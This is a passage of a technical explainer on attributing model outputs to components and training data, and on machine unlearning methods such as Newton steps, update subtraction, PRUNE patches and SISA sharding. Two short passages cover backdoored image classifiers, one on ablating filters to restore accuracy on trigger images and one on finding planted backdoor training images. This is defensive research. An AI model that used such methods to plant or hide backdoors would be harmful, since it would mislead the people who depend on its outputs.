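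| Model | Components | Subsets used | COAR | Separate ablation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

COAR was the most accurate on every model, but it needs far more runs of the model per image than computing a gradient does. Its accuracy also fell when more components were ablated in the test than in the data used to fit the regression. For ResNet-50, raising the share of ablated components from 5% to 10% lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48.

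Shah and colleagues also used the scores in five editing tests. In one, ablating 25 filters raised a classifier's accuracy on images containing a backdoor trigger from 37% to 84%. In another, ablating eight filters lowered accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with little effect on other classes. These results show that the scores can identify useful components to ablate, but not which training examples shaped those components.

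The choice of summary also matters in the editing method. Shah and colleagues require an edit to have a small mean absolute effect on images it shouldn't affect, but they choose components partly by their signed mean score on those images. A component that raises the output on half of those images and lowers it on the other half could have a signed mean of zero. Their ranking penalises components with widely varying scores, which makes choosing such a component less likely but doesn't rule it out.

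Shah and colleagues warn that "ablation is not removal". Setting weights to zero leaves the rest of the network in place and gives later layers activations unlike those they received in training. A COAR score therefore includes the effect of these unfamiliar activations and depends on how the component is ablated.

### When components back each other up

COAR predicts the effect of ablating several components by adding their scores, but components often interact. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two components is present and 0 if both are missing. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so scoring them by separate ablations gives both a score of 0. If COAR ablates a random 10% of the components, each of the two has an effect only in the roughly 10% of cases where the other is also missing. Each therefore gets a score of about 0.1, and COAR predicts that ablating both will lower the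 output by about 0.2 instead of 1.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a real case of this in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the model's preference for the right name, but ablating all three changes that preference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

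Gong and colleagues find the backups by ablating the three main heads first, then measuring how much this increases the effect of ablating each other head. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But it requires knowing the main heads in advance.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) keeps the random ablations but replaces the linear regression with boosted trees, which can represent interactions. The paper uses the results to choose which attention heads to ablate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while preserving its accuracy on history questions. The model stayed more accurate than when heads were chosen with a linear fit. Interactions between heads in the same layer also mattered more in later layers.

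Single scores can still work well for single components. In *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), scores for how strongly a component feeds later layers predicted the damage from cutting that connection, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers of Pythia models. That test cut off one component at a time, so it doesn't show whether adding the scores would predict the effect of cutting off several. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) also criticise additive scores and measure interactions between two or three particles. But they perturb the particles in the input rather than the network's components, so their results are closer to feature attribution.

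### From example to component to output

To connect training data to an output through components, one can combine two sets of scores. Influence functions confined to a component estimate how removing a training example would shift it. The gradient of the output shows how sensitive the output is to that shift. Multiplying the two for each component and adding the results gives the example's local score:

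local score ≈ Σ (sensitivity of the output to the component) × (shift in the component)

To see how the bank's two scores could arise, suppose removing the example would shift component a by 0.2 and component b by −0.1.

| | Sensitivity to a | Sensitivity to b | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.5 |
| Second applicant | −2 | 1 | −2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.5 |

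The signed mean is still 0 and the mean absolute value is still 0.5. The chain also shows that most of the effect passes through a, which contributes 0.6 to the first score and −0.4 to the second, while b contributes −0.1 to each.

The mean absolute value has to come after the chaining. Averaging the absolute sensitivities first gives 2.5 for a and 1 for b. Multiplying these by the absolute shifts gives 0.6 instead of 0.5, because it ignores the partial cancellation between a and b for the first applicant. An example's shifts are the same for every output if the components are blocks of parameters, but shifts in activations depend on the input and need calculating for each one.

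The chain relies on the shifts being small and the output responding to them almost linearly. Suppose the output is a × b and both start at 1. If a shifts by 0.2 and b by −0.1, the chain predicts that the output will rise by 0.1, and the true rise is 0.08. If the shifts are ten times as large, the chain predicts a rise of 1, but b becomes 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.

The components also have to cover every route from the training example to the output. Suppose removing the example also shifts a third component by 0.3, and the first applicant's sensitivity to that component is −2. This adds −0.6, so the true effect is −0.1, while a trace through a and b alone would give 0.5, which has the wrong sign.

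Counting a route twice causes the opposite problem. Suppose b is always twice a, and the output equals b. If the removal raises a by 0.2, b and the output both rise by 0.4. But the output rises by 2 for each unit of a and by 1 for each unit of b, so the chain gives 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, twice the actual change. Holding b fixed when measuring the sensitivity to a avoids this, because that sensitivity is then zero and the chain gives 0.4.

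Dividing all the model's parameters into blocks that don't overlap covers every route once. The chain is then the influence function split by layer, with the same errors in predicting the results of retraining. Nobody seems to have chained COAR scores with example-to-component scores and tested the results by retraining.

### Small shifts and full ablations

COAR scores can't simply replace the sensitivities in the chain. A sensitivity is the change in output per unit of shift in a component's activation, while a COAR score estimates the effect of switching the component off. Suppose a component's activation is 4 and the output rises by 3 for each unit of activation. Switching the component off lowers the output by 12. Multiplying 12 by a shift of 0.2 gives 2.4, but the shift actually changes the output by 0.6.

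If the output is linear in the activation, dividing the ablation effect by the activation gives the correct sensitivity. Otherwise, the ablation effect and the sensitivity can be unrelated. If the output rises with the activation only up to 1 and then stays flat, the sensitivity at an activation of 4 is zero, but ablating the component lowers the output by 1. If the output is a² − 4a, the sensitivity at an activation of 4 is 4, but ablating the component changes nothing because the output is 0 at both a = 4 and a = 0.

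This difference matters in real models. On all three classifiers in the COAR experiments, estimating ablation effects from gradients was less accurate than performing the ablations. *reward-lens* (2026) reports a related mismatch in models that score the quality of a reply. The late layers made the largest direct contributions to the score, but disrupting their activations had almost no effect. Disrupting early layers had the largest effects, even though their direct contributions were unremarkable. An early layer can also affect the score through all the later layers, and its direct contribution doesn't include these indirect effects.

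Removing one example from a large dataset usually shifts each component only slightly, so sensitivity is the more relevant measure.

### Why scores for a group don't add up

Suppose the output is 1 if a model has learned a fact and 0 otherwise, and either of two documents is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one document leaves the output at 1, so the separate removal effects add up to zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. Summing the effects of adding each document gives a total that is too large. If the model starts with neither, adding either one raises the output by 1, but so does adding both, so the sum is twice the true effect.

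The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that the total effect of a group of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their individual effects. For complementary documents, where the model needs both to learn the fact, the total effect is smaller than the sum.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo et al.) corrects the usual sum by adding a term for each pair of examples. The term reflects how the output's sensitivity changes as the parameters move. In tests on groups of similar examples, this correction improved the rank correlation with retraining for all six combinations of dataset and model, by up to 0.67.

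They also used the correction, which accounts for overlap between examples, to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 66.9 over seven tasks. Selecting examples without the correction gave an average of 57.3, which was worse than the 63.0 from choosing them at random.

But the correction solves only part of the problem. In the example with four numbers, the output is the parameter itself, so its sensitivity to the parameter never changes. The correction is therefore zero, and the estimated effect of removing the 2 and the 10 is still half the true one. The correction can also miss the interaction between two documents that state the same fact. If the model has learned the fact well, both documents' gradients are near zero, and so is their interaction term. An earlier method in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*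 (2019) instead corrects the estimated shift in the parameters, but it was unstable in Heo and colleagues' tests.

### Averaging over many datasets

Another response is to measure an example's effect on many different subsets of the data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, do this with Data Shapley, which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in a random order and retraining after each addition. An example's value is its average contribution to performance over all possible orders:

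φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where V(S) is the performance of a model trained on subset S. The sum covers every subset without example i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size. The values of all n examples add up to the total gain in performance from training on the full dataset. They also add up across test inputs when performance is a sum over those inputs, so Data Shapley can give local or global scores.

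A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's output from which examples the model was trained on. It is the equivalent of COAR for training data, except that each subset of the data requires training a new model. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the original version in 2022, and Butler and colleagues describe it as a sparse linear regression. Its coefficients depend on how much of the data the subsets keep.

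The table compares these scores for the two pairs of documents. Each score measures the benefit of including one document.

| Score | Each of two duplicates | Each of two complementary documents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Linear datamodel, 90% of data kept | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Linear datamodel, 50% of data kept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Data Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing either pair has a true effect of 1, which equals the sum of the pair's Shapley values. But the values don't show that removing one duplicate loses nothing, while removing one complementary document loses the fact.

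*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) gives an example with three data providers. In one scenario, each provider has different data that adds a third of the model's performance. In the other, providers 1 and 2 have identical data, either copy of which gives two thirds of the performance, and provider 3's data adds the rest. Every provider has a Shapley value of ⅓ in both scenarios, but keeping only providers 1 and 3 gives two thirds of the performance in the first and all of it in the second.

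Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how examples combine, a test using only Shapley values isn't guaranteed to choose the better of two datasets more reliably than guessing. The same is true of leave-one-out scores. But they also show that Data Shapley selects the best subset when the data divides into good and bad examples and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers performance. This may explain why Data Shapley works well for finding labelling errors.

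Ghorbani and Zou's experiments fit this explanation. Data Shapley found mislabelled examples faster than leave-one-out scores, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three models. Data Shapley also gave Nottingham, one of 22 British health centres in the data, a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly.

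Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every possible subset of the examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orderings of the examples and stop adding examples once performance barely improves. Covert and Lee still describe the method as challenging for datasets with more than about 10,000 examples.

A datamodel can distinguish duplicates from complementary documents if it includes interaction terms. For two duplicates, the output is k₁ + k₂ − k₁k₂, where each k is 1 if the document is present and 0 otherwise. For complementary documents, it is k₁k₂. Butler and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the results of training on subsets of CIFAR-10. They found redundant groups of very similar images, and groups from different classes that were more useful together than separately. I think fitting such a model is the most direct way to estimate the effect of removing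 a group, but it requires retraining many models and may still miss groups that the random subsets rarely remove together.

### Scoring a subset by lost information

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* avoids adding up individual scores by scoring each subset as a whole. Tailor and colleagues measure how much more uncertain a prediction would become without the subset S. They approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction, and calculate

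information loss = ½ · ln(variance without S / variance with all the data)

Suppose an unknown quantity has a variance of 1 before training, and each of two duplicate documents provides a measurement of it with an error variance of 0.01. Removing one document loses 0.34 units of information, but removing both loses 2.65. The score therefore reflects that either document can largely replace the other.

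The score measures a change in uncertainty rather than in the output. It has no sign, so it can't show whether removing the subset would raise or lower the output. The Gaussian process's variance doesn't depend directly on the labels, so correcting a wrong label would change the score only if it changed the network used to build the approximation.

The method often found subsets of training data whose removal changed predictions. For each correctly classified test example, Tailor and colleagues removed the highest-ranked training examples from the same class and retrained the model. On small pictures of clothing, this caused more errors than removing examples chosen by any of the older methods. TRAK did almost as well on CIFAR-10, and an EK-FAC influence function did better on a text task when the removed groups were small.

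In a test with planted backdoor images, the information-loss method found all 50 relevant training images in its top 50, while the influence function found about 6% of them. But simply comparing the network's internal representations found 98.5% of them.

Tailor and colleagues also trained new models on only 500 selected CIFAR-10 images. Selecting them by information gain, a related score that measures how much a subset reduces uncertainty when it is the only training data, worked best. It gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for images chosen by the influence function. The information-loss score did much worse than information gain, because a subset can be hard to replace without being enough to train a good model. Much of the influence function's poor result came from choosing too many images from some classes, and requiring equal numbers from each class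 improved its accuracy substantially.

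## Using the scores to edit a trained model

Suppose the bank traces a wrongly refused loan to 40 past customers who repaid their loans but were recorded as having defaulted. It now has five main options for changing the model.

| Edit | What it needs | What it costs | What else it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the examples | All the remaining data and the training code | A full training run | Anything useful the model learned only from those examples |
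| Refit one partition | A model with separate formulas and a record of the examples behind each | Very little | Other inputs in that partition |
| Adjust selected parameters | Gradients for the examples, and often curvature or saved versions of the model | Usually much less than retraining | Any ability that uses the same parameters |
| Ablate a component | The finished model and scores for its components | Almost nothing once the scores exist | Everything else the component does |
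| Change the examples and train again | The training data and a corrected version of each example | A full training run | Behaviour on similar inputs |

Only retraining without the data gives the effect of removing it by definition. Refitting a partition gives the same result if retraining would have left its boundaries unchanged. Ablating a component removes no training data, and other components may take over its function, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The bank should probably correct the 40 records and retrain the model, since the customers' other details are still useful.

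A new training run may be too expensive for a large language model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduces a method that removes a capability by editing a small part of the model. Retraining all the parameters took about 18.5 hours, and the method ran about 34 times as fast. The retraining must have started from an already trained model, because training one from scratch takes far longer.

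### The Newton step

A Newton step replaces retraining with one calculation. It moves the parameters to the point where the loss on the remaining data would be lowest if that loss were exactly bowl-shaped. At the trained parameters θ̂, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the gradient on the remaining data is minus the sum of the gradients gᵢ of the removed examples. The step is therefore

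θ_new = θ̂ + H_R⁻¹ · Σ gᵢ

where H_R is the curvature of the total loss on the remaining data.

In the example with four numbers (2, 4, 4 and 10, with a mean of 5), suppose we remove the 2 and the 10. Their gradients are 3 and −5, which add up to −2. The two remaining numbers have a total curvature of 2, so the step is −1 and the new mean is 4, which is exactly the mean of the remaining numbers. Adding up the influence estimates gave only half this change.

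The same step can correct an example instead of removing it. It then uses the old example's gradient minus the corrected example's, and the curvature of the corrected dataset. If the 10 was a typing error for 6, the difference is −5 − (−1) = −4. Dividing by the total curvature of 4 gives −1, which moves the estimate from 5 to 4, the mean of 2, 4, 4 and 6.

For linear models, a 2020 method called certified removal combines the Newton step with ideas from differential privacy. It guarantees that the updated model is statistically hard to distinguish from one retrained without the data. This doesn't extend to neural networks, because their losses aren't bowl-shaped. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an update based on influence functions and curvature on several networks. On shopping records, using the update to forget 100 of 38,758 training examples lowered test accuracy by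 12 percentage points, while retraining without them hardly changed it. The damage was also hard to predict. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by 7.1 points after the update forgot 300 examples but by only 0.7 after it forgot 500.

An editor can restrict the step to selected parameters by using only their gradients and their block of the curvature matrix. This makes the matrix smaller and leaves the other parameters unchanged, but it can prevent the intended change. In the earlier network with one parameter in each of two layers, the output depends only on the first parameter, which changes only to compensate for a change in the second. If the editor can change only the second parameter, the output stays the same.

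Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, propose selecting parameters by their own curvature, which is the diagonal of the Hessian. In the abstract they favour the parameters with the largest curvature, but in the main text they favour those with the smallest, along which the loss is flat. The choice matters because a Newton step moves parameters with less curvature further. If two parameters each have a gradient of 1 and their curvatures are 10 and 0.1, the step moves the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Selecting only the second keeps nearly all of the movement, but a local approximation is less reliable over such a long step.

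Other methods select layers, weights or neurons by tracing activations or comparing gradients. *SIMU* (2025) notes that most of this work used models like BERT, so it may not apply to models that generate text.

### Subtracting what training added

If the developer saved the training updates, they can also subtract those that involved the unwanted data. Amnesiac unlearning does this for every batch that contained a removed example. But this also subtracts the effect of other examples in those batches that the developer wants to keep, and it doesn't correct later updates, which would have been different without the removed data. In the earlier two-step run, subtracting the first example's update of 0.5 from the final 1.75 gives 1.25, while retraining without that example gives 1.5.

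In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2025) subtract only part of each update. During training, they set a share of the update's entries to zero in every layer and store the rest. They discard more in the early layers (for instance 90%), which learn general features, and less in the last ones (40% to 50%). This reduced storage by about 75% on average.

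The method was tested by removing one whole class from each of four image datasets. The table shows accuracy on the remaining classes for one network per dataset. Every model had zero accuracy on the removed class.

| Dataset and network | Retraining | Full subtraction | Partial subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), LeNet | 97.8% | 65.9% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 73.7% |
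| House numbers (SVHN), VGG-19 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 90.1% |
| CT scans of organs, ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 18.0% | 89.9% |

Across the 12 combinations of dataset and network, partial subtraction was on average 2.3 points less accurate than retraining, and 6.4 points less accurate in the worst case. The comparison puts full subtraction at a disadvantage, because that method normally includes some fine-tuning afterwards to repair the model. The averages also don't show how much accuracy varied between classes. On CIFAR-10, the edited ResNet-18 correctly classified 78.3% of images in one retained class but only 44.7% in another.

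The method has no formal guarantee. Zero accuracy on a class shows that the model no longer gives that answer, but a developer could get the same result by blocking that output without changing any parameters. Gogineni and Nadimi removed only whole classes, so their results don't show how well the method would remove a few scattered examples.

Model State Arithmetic needs a saved checkpoint (a copy of the model from partway through training) instead of every update. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise "Undo Button" for AI Memory*, the developer takes a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the unwanted data, trains it briefly on that data, and records how the parameters change. The developer then subtracts this "forget vector" from the final model. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), which introduced the method, multiplies the vector by an adjustable factor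 α before subtracting it. In the two-step run, the vector is 0.5, and subtracting all of it gives 1.25 again. The correct answer requires α = 0.5, which the developer would not know without retraining.

The method removed fictional biographies and copyrighted books while largely preserving the models' other abilities, and it worked even with very early checkpoints. *Revisiting the Past* warns that the method could also erase useful safety behaviour.

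### A patch for one partition

Li and colleagues' method, PRUNE, leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small network that acts in only one partition. It works on networks whose final layers use ReLUs. To "forget" an example, it finds the boundaries of the example's partition, then uses linear programming to find the smallest linear change to the outputs that gives the example a wrong label. A gate applies the change only to inputs that meet all of the partition's boundary conditions.

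Li and colleagues prove that such a patch always exists for a single example. They state that it changes the model's prediction on that example and on no other training data. Leaving the other predictions unchanged seems to require that no other training example lies in the same partition, because the patch changes the label throughout the partition. For groups, they cluster the examples so that one patch can cover several, and guarantee only that predictions change on at least a chosen share of the group. They give no guarantee about predictions on the rest of the data.

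They tested groups of 100 to 500 random examples. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 300.

| Dataset | Removed examples, retraining | Removed examples, PRUNE | Test set, PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 1.7 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Human activity data | 1.3 | 92.5 | 0.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.3 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.7 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

A model retrained without the removed examples still classifies most of them correctly, because it learns the same patterns from similar examples. PRUNE makes the model misclassify nearly all of them, so its result is very far from the effect of removing them. Its certificate guarantees that the model's answer changes, but not that the data has stopped influencing the model.

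Li and colleagues chose this goal because they worry that a company could claim to have deleted someone's data when it hasn't. Retraining changes the outputs too little for an outsider to tell, whereas a wrong answer is easy to check. But a wrong answer doesn't prove deletion, because anyone who removes the patch gets the original network back. PRUNE can also be slow. Forgetting 300 handwritten digits took 83% as long as training the network from scratch.

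### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

If the developer can train the model again, they can also change the weight or content of the influential examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 instructions and responses. Using influence functions, they picked the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that should most strengthen abstention, which they call "helpful", and the 1,600 that should most weaken it, which they call "harmful". They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after one of three changes:

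- deleting the selected examples
- doubling their weight in the loss
- keeping the instructions but replacing the responses, either with refusals to answer or with statements of compliance

Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects that didn't reliably beat the same changes to random examples. Abstention sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Neither using other weights nor changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead helped.

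Rewriting the selected responses as refusals had much larger effects. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained at the end of training.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" rewritten | "Harmful" rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
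| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The effects also changed during training. Rewriting the "helpful" examples often caused a large early rise that gradually faded, while the effect of rewriting the "harmful" ones tended to build more slowly and keep growing. An editor who tested only an early checkpoint could therefore choose the wrong set. For Gemma, however, rewriting its "helpful" examples had the larger final effect.

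The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. After Luo and colleagues rewrote the "harmful" examples, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%, though overall accuracy hardly changed. OLMo2-1B's score on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples lowered it by a similar amount.

The results for refusing dangerous requests were more mixed. On one test, OLMo2-7B's safety score started at 0.79. It was 0.78 after deleting the "helpful" examples, 0.88 after rewriting them as refusals and 0.33 after rewriting them as compliance. Rewriting random examples as compliance lowered the score to 0.35, so choosing examples by influence added little in that case. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals also roughly halved the model's score on a test of whether it wrongly refuses harmless requests.

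The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing examples to rewrite, even though they didn't accurately predict the effects of changing an example's weight, which was their intended purpose. Deletion worked better for Kowal and colleagues, but half of each of their main datasets taught the bad trait, so deleting the top-ranked examples removed much of the data that taught it. In Luo and colleagues' data, the remaining 97.5% of the examples may have taught the models much the same habits about when to answer.

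### Whether to edit where the information is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that a fact can be changed by editing weights in a different place from where existing methods located it. This challenged the usual assumption behind methods that adjust selected parameters, which is that the best place to edit is where the model stores the information. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues found another problem, which is that the neurons such methods pick out for one memorised text are largely the same as those for others.

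*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on two language models with seven and eight billion parameters. The goal was to make the models forget 10% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors while keeping the rest. Three localisation methods each selected 10% of the vectors that certain layers use to store facts. Editing a random 10% of the vectors balanced forgetting and keeping better than editing those selected by any of the three methods.

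This could mean that the methods chose the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues also created a case where they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the data to keep, then taught it the remaining facts while allowing only a chosen 10% of the vectors to change. They then tried to remove those facts by editing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, editing the same vectors gave no significant advantage.

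Boglioni and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design. They planted the personal details of invented people in known, randomly scattered weights of models with one and seven billion parameters. They measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change during unlearning identified the weights that stored the details, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the locations of those weights scored 0.915. Its edits were also harder to undo. After some further training on other people's details, the model edited this way leaked the fewest of the removed addresses.

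Lee and colleagues tested whether the model still gave the facts, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the facts came back. Editing unrelated weights might suppress an answer but leave the stored information intact, which would fit both results. But Boglioni and colleagues' main comparison changes both the location edited and the unlearning method, so it doesn't show how much the location contributed. Numerical details such as phone numbers were as hard to recover after the best existing method as after the one given the location.

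Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mechanistic Unlearning* why the kind of location may matter. A model first looks up a fact in some layers and then extracts it in later ones. Methods that trace which components affect the output tend to pick out the extraction stage. *Mechanistic Unlearning* argues that if an edit blocks only that stage, the fact is still present in the model's activations and an attacker may find another way to extract it. In tests on sports facts and a broader set of facts, edits to the lookup layers had fewer side effects and held up better when Guo and colleagues rephrased the questions or tried to reteach the facts.

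Knowing where a model stores knowledge may not be enough to remove it without damaging other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where knowledge is stored from how much structure it shares with knowledge the model should keep. If the same weights support the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept, even a perfectly placed edit will affect both.

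The evidence suggests that editing in the right location can make an edit last longer, but common localisation methods often fail to find that location. Both experiments with known locations forced the information into chosen weights, whereas ordinary training may spread it more widely. None of these studies used influence scores confined to components to choose where to edit, so it is not yet known whether those scores would do better.

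### Checking an edit

The most direct way to check an edit is to compare the edited model with several models retrained without the data, on both the removed examples and others. The retrained models' average behaviour is the target, and the variation between them shows how close a match to expect. If the retrained models give a removed example's label a probability of about 0.8 and the edited model gives it 0.02, the edit has lowered the probability too far.

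This comparison is also necessary when using a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training data. In Li and colleagues' tests on models retrained without the removed examples, the attack wrongly flagged 78% to 84% of those examples as training data. After PRUNE, it flagged at most 5%. The patched model therefore behaves very differently from a retrained one, even though its lower figure looks better.

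If retraining a large model is impractical, one can train a smaller model on invented facts and practise removing them. In Lee and colleagues' design, the model trained only on the data to keep exists before training on the other facts begins, so it is easy to compare the edited model with it.

A check for damage to other abilities should include some that are close to the removed material. Boglioni and colleagues used different types of personal detail for the facts to remove and the facts to keep, because some methods did badly when both were of the same type. Their results may therefore understate the side effects of removing one person's email address while keeping everyone else's. The timing of the check also matters, because unlearning methods usually do more damage the longer they run. Lee and colleagues therefore compared how much the model had forgotten under each method when it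 still had 95% of its original general ability.

Brief further training can show whether an edit erased information or only hid it. Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models on a separate set of personal details, then asked for each removed detail 200 times and counted how many of 100 people had their details leaked at least once. The new data didn't contain the removed details, so any correct answer that wasn't a lucky guess had to come from information still in the weights.

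If the further training covers the removed subject, the edited model may learn it again, so one should compare it with a retrained model given the same training. If the edited model recovers much faster, it probably kept some of the original knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* reports that its edits could delay recovery by an attacker who had examples from the removed subject, which is useful but not the same as erasing the knowledge.

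### A decision procedure

An editor could combine the local score, the global score and path frequency as follows.

1. Decide whether the aim is to delete data or change behaviour. Deleting data calls for retraining, or for a model built for removal. The remaining steps are for changing behaviour.
2. Use local scores to find the training examples behind the unwanted output. Retraining experiments have tested this step, with good results for some models and tasks and poor results for others.
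3. Check the examples' global scores. If they have little effect elsewhere, deleting them is reasonable. If many outputs depend on them, correct or rewrite them instead. Researchers have tested deletion and rewriting separately, but not this rule for choosing between them.
4. Check how common the examples' paths are. On a rare path, look for near-duplicates and consider a change limited to that partition. On a common path, expect side effects and test more widely. No one appears to have tested path frequency as a guide to editing.
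5. Train again with the changed data if possible. Otherwise, adjust selected parameters, and include a random selection of the same size as a control. Lee and colleagues' results show why the control is necessary.
6. Compare the result with retrained models where possible, measure nearby and unrelated abilities, and try brief further training. Researchers have used all three checks, and each can reveal failures that the others miss.

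## Training a model so that data can be removed with its parts

Editing a trained model is hard partly because ordinary training lets every example change every parameter. An alternative is to limit which component each example can change during training, so that deleting the component later also removes what the model learned from the example. The removal is exact if nothing outside the component ever depended on the example, even indirectly. Otherwise it is approximate, and its accuracy has to be measured.

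### Separate models for separate data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which randomly divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, usually by majority vote. The models share no updates, so deleting an example only requires retraining the model for its shard. The deletion is exact in the same sense as in DaRE forests.

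Suppose the bank divides 100,000 customers into ten equal shards and trains one model on each. To delete one customer's data, it retrains one model on the other 9,999 customers in that shard, which is just under a tenth of the work of retraining on everyone.

Slices reduce the work further. Each model trains on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two, and so on, and the bank saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. When a customer is deleted, retraining starts from the checkpoint saved just before that customer's slice was added. With ten slices, retraining repeats 18% of the shard's training if the customer was in the last slice, and 70% on average. The average stays above two thirds however many slices there are, because a deletion from an early slice means repeating nearly everything.

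The saving disappears as deletions spread over the shards. If the bank processes K deletions together, and each is equally likely to fall in any of S shards, the expected share of models it has to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ.

| Deletions processed together | Expected share of ten models to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 96% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped helping at about three deletions per shard. Processing deletions one at a time doesn't avoid this, since 30 separate deletions would take as much work as three full training runs. However, they cite evidence that real requests are rare, at around one per million examples. A developer who knows which people are most likely to request deletion can also group their data in a few small shards. In a simulation with images of house numbers, this reduced retraining but lowered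 accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%.

SISA's main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA processed eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from the house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right label among the top five predictions fell by 19.45 points. Predictions also take more computation, because every model has to run.

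Starting each model from one already trained on public data shrinks the accuracy loss. When the base model was trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 was split into ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But SISA then gives no quick way to remove a picture that the base model learned from.

SISA also makes it possible to answer some attribution questions without retraining. If the bank's ten models vote seven to three to refuse a loan, deleting one customer's data can change at most one vote, so no single deletion could reverse the decision. This applies only to the ensemble, and a single network trained on all the data might depend on that customer differently.

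*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee also requires people's deletion requests not to depend on the published models. If customers request deletion because of what the models predicted, the models left in place helped determine which data was deleted, so they may no longer resemble freshly trained ones. Choosing each shard independently, so that shards can overlap, makes guarantees possible in this case too.

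The developer also has to choose SISA before training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes sharding and checkpointing as impractical for a model already trained and deployed.

### Separate experts around a shared model

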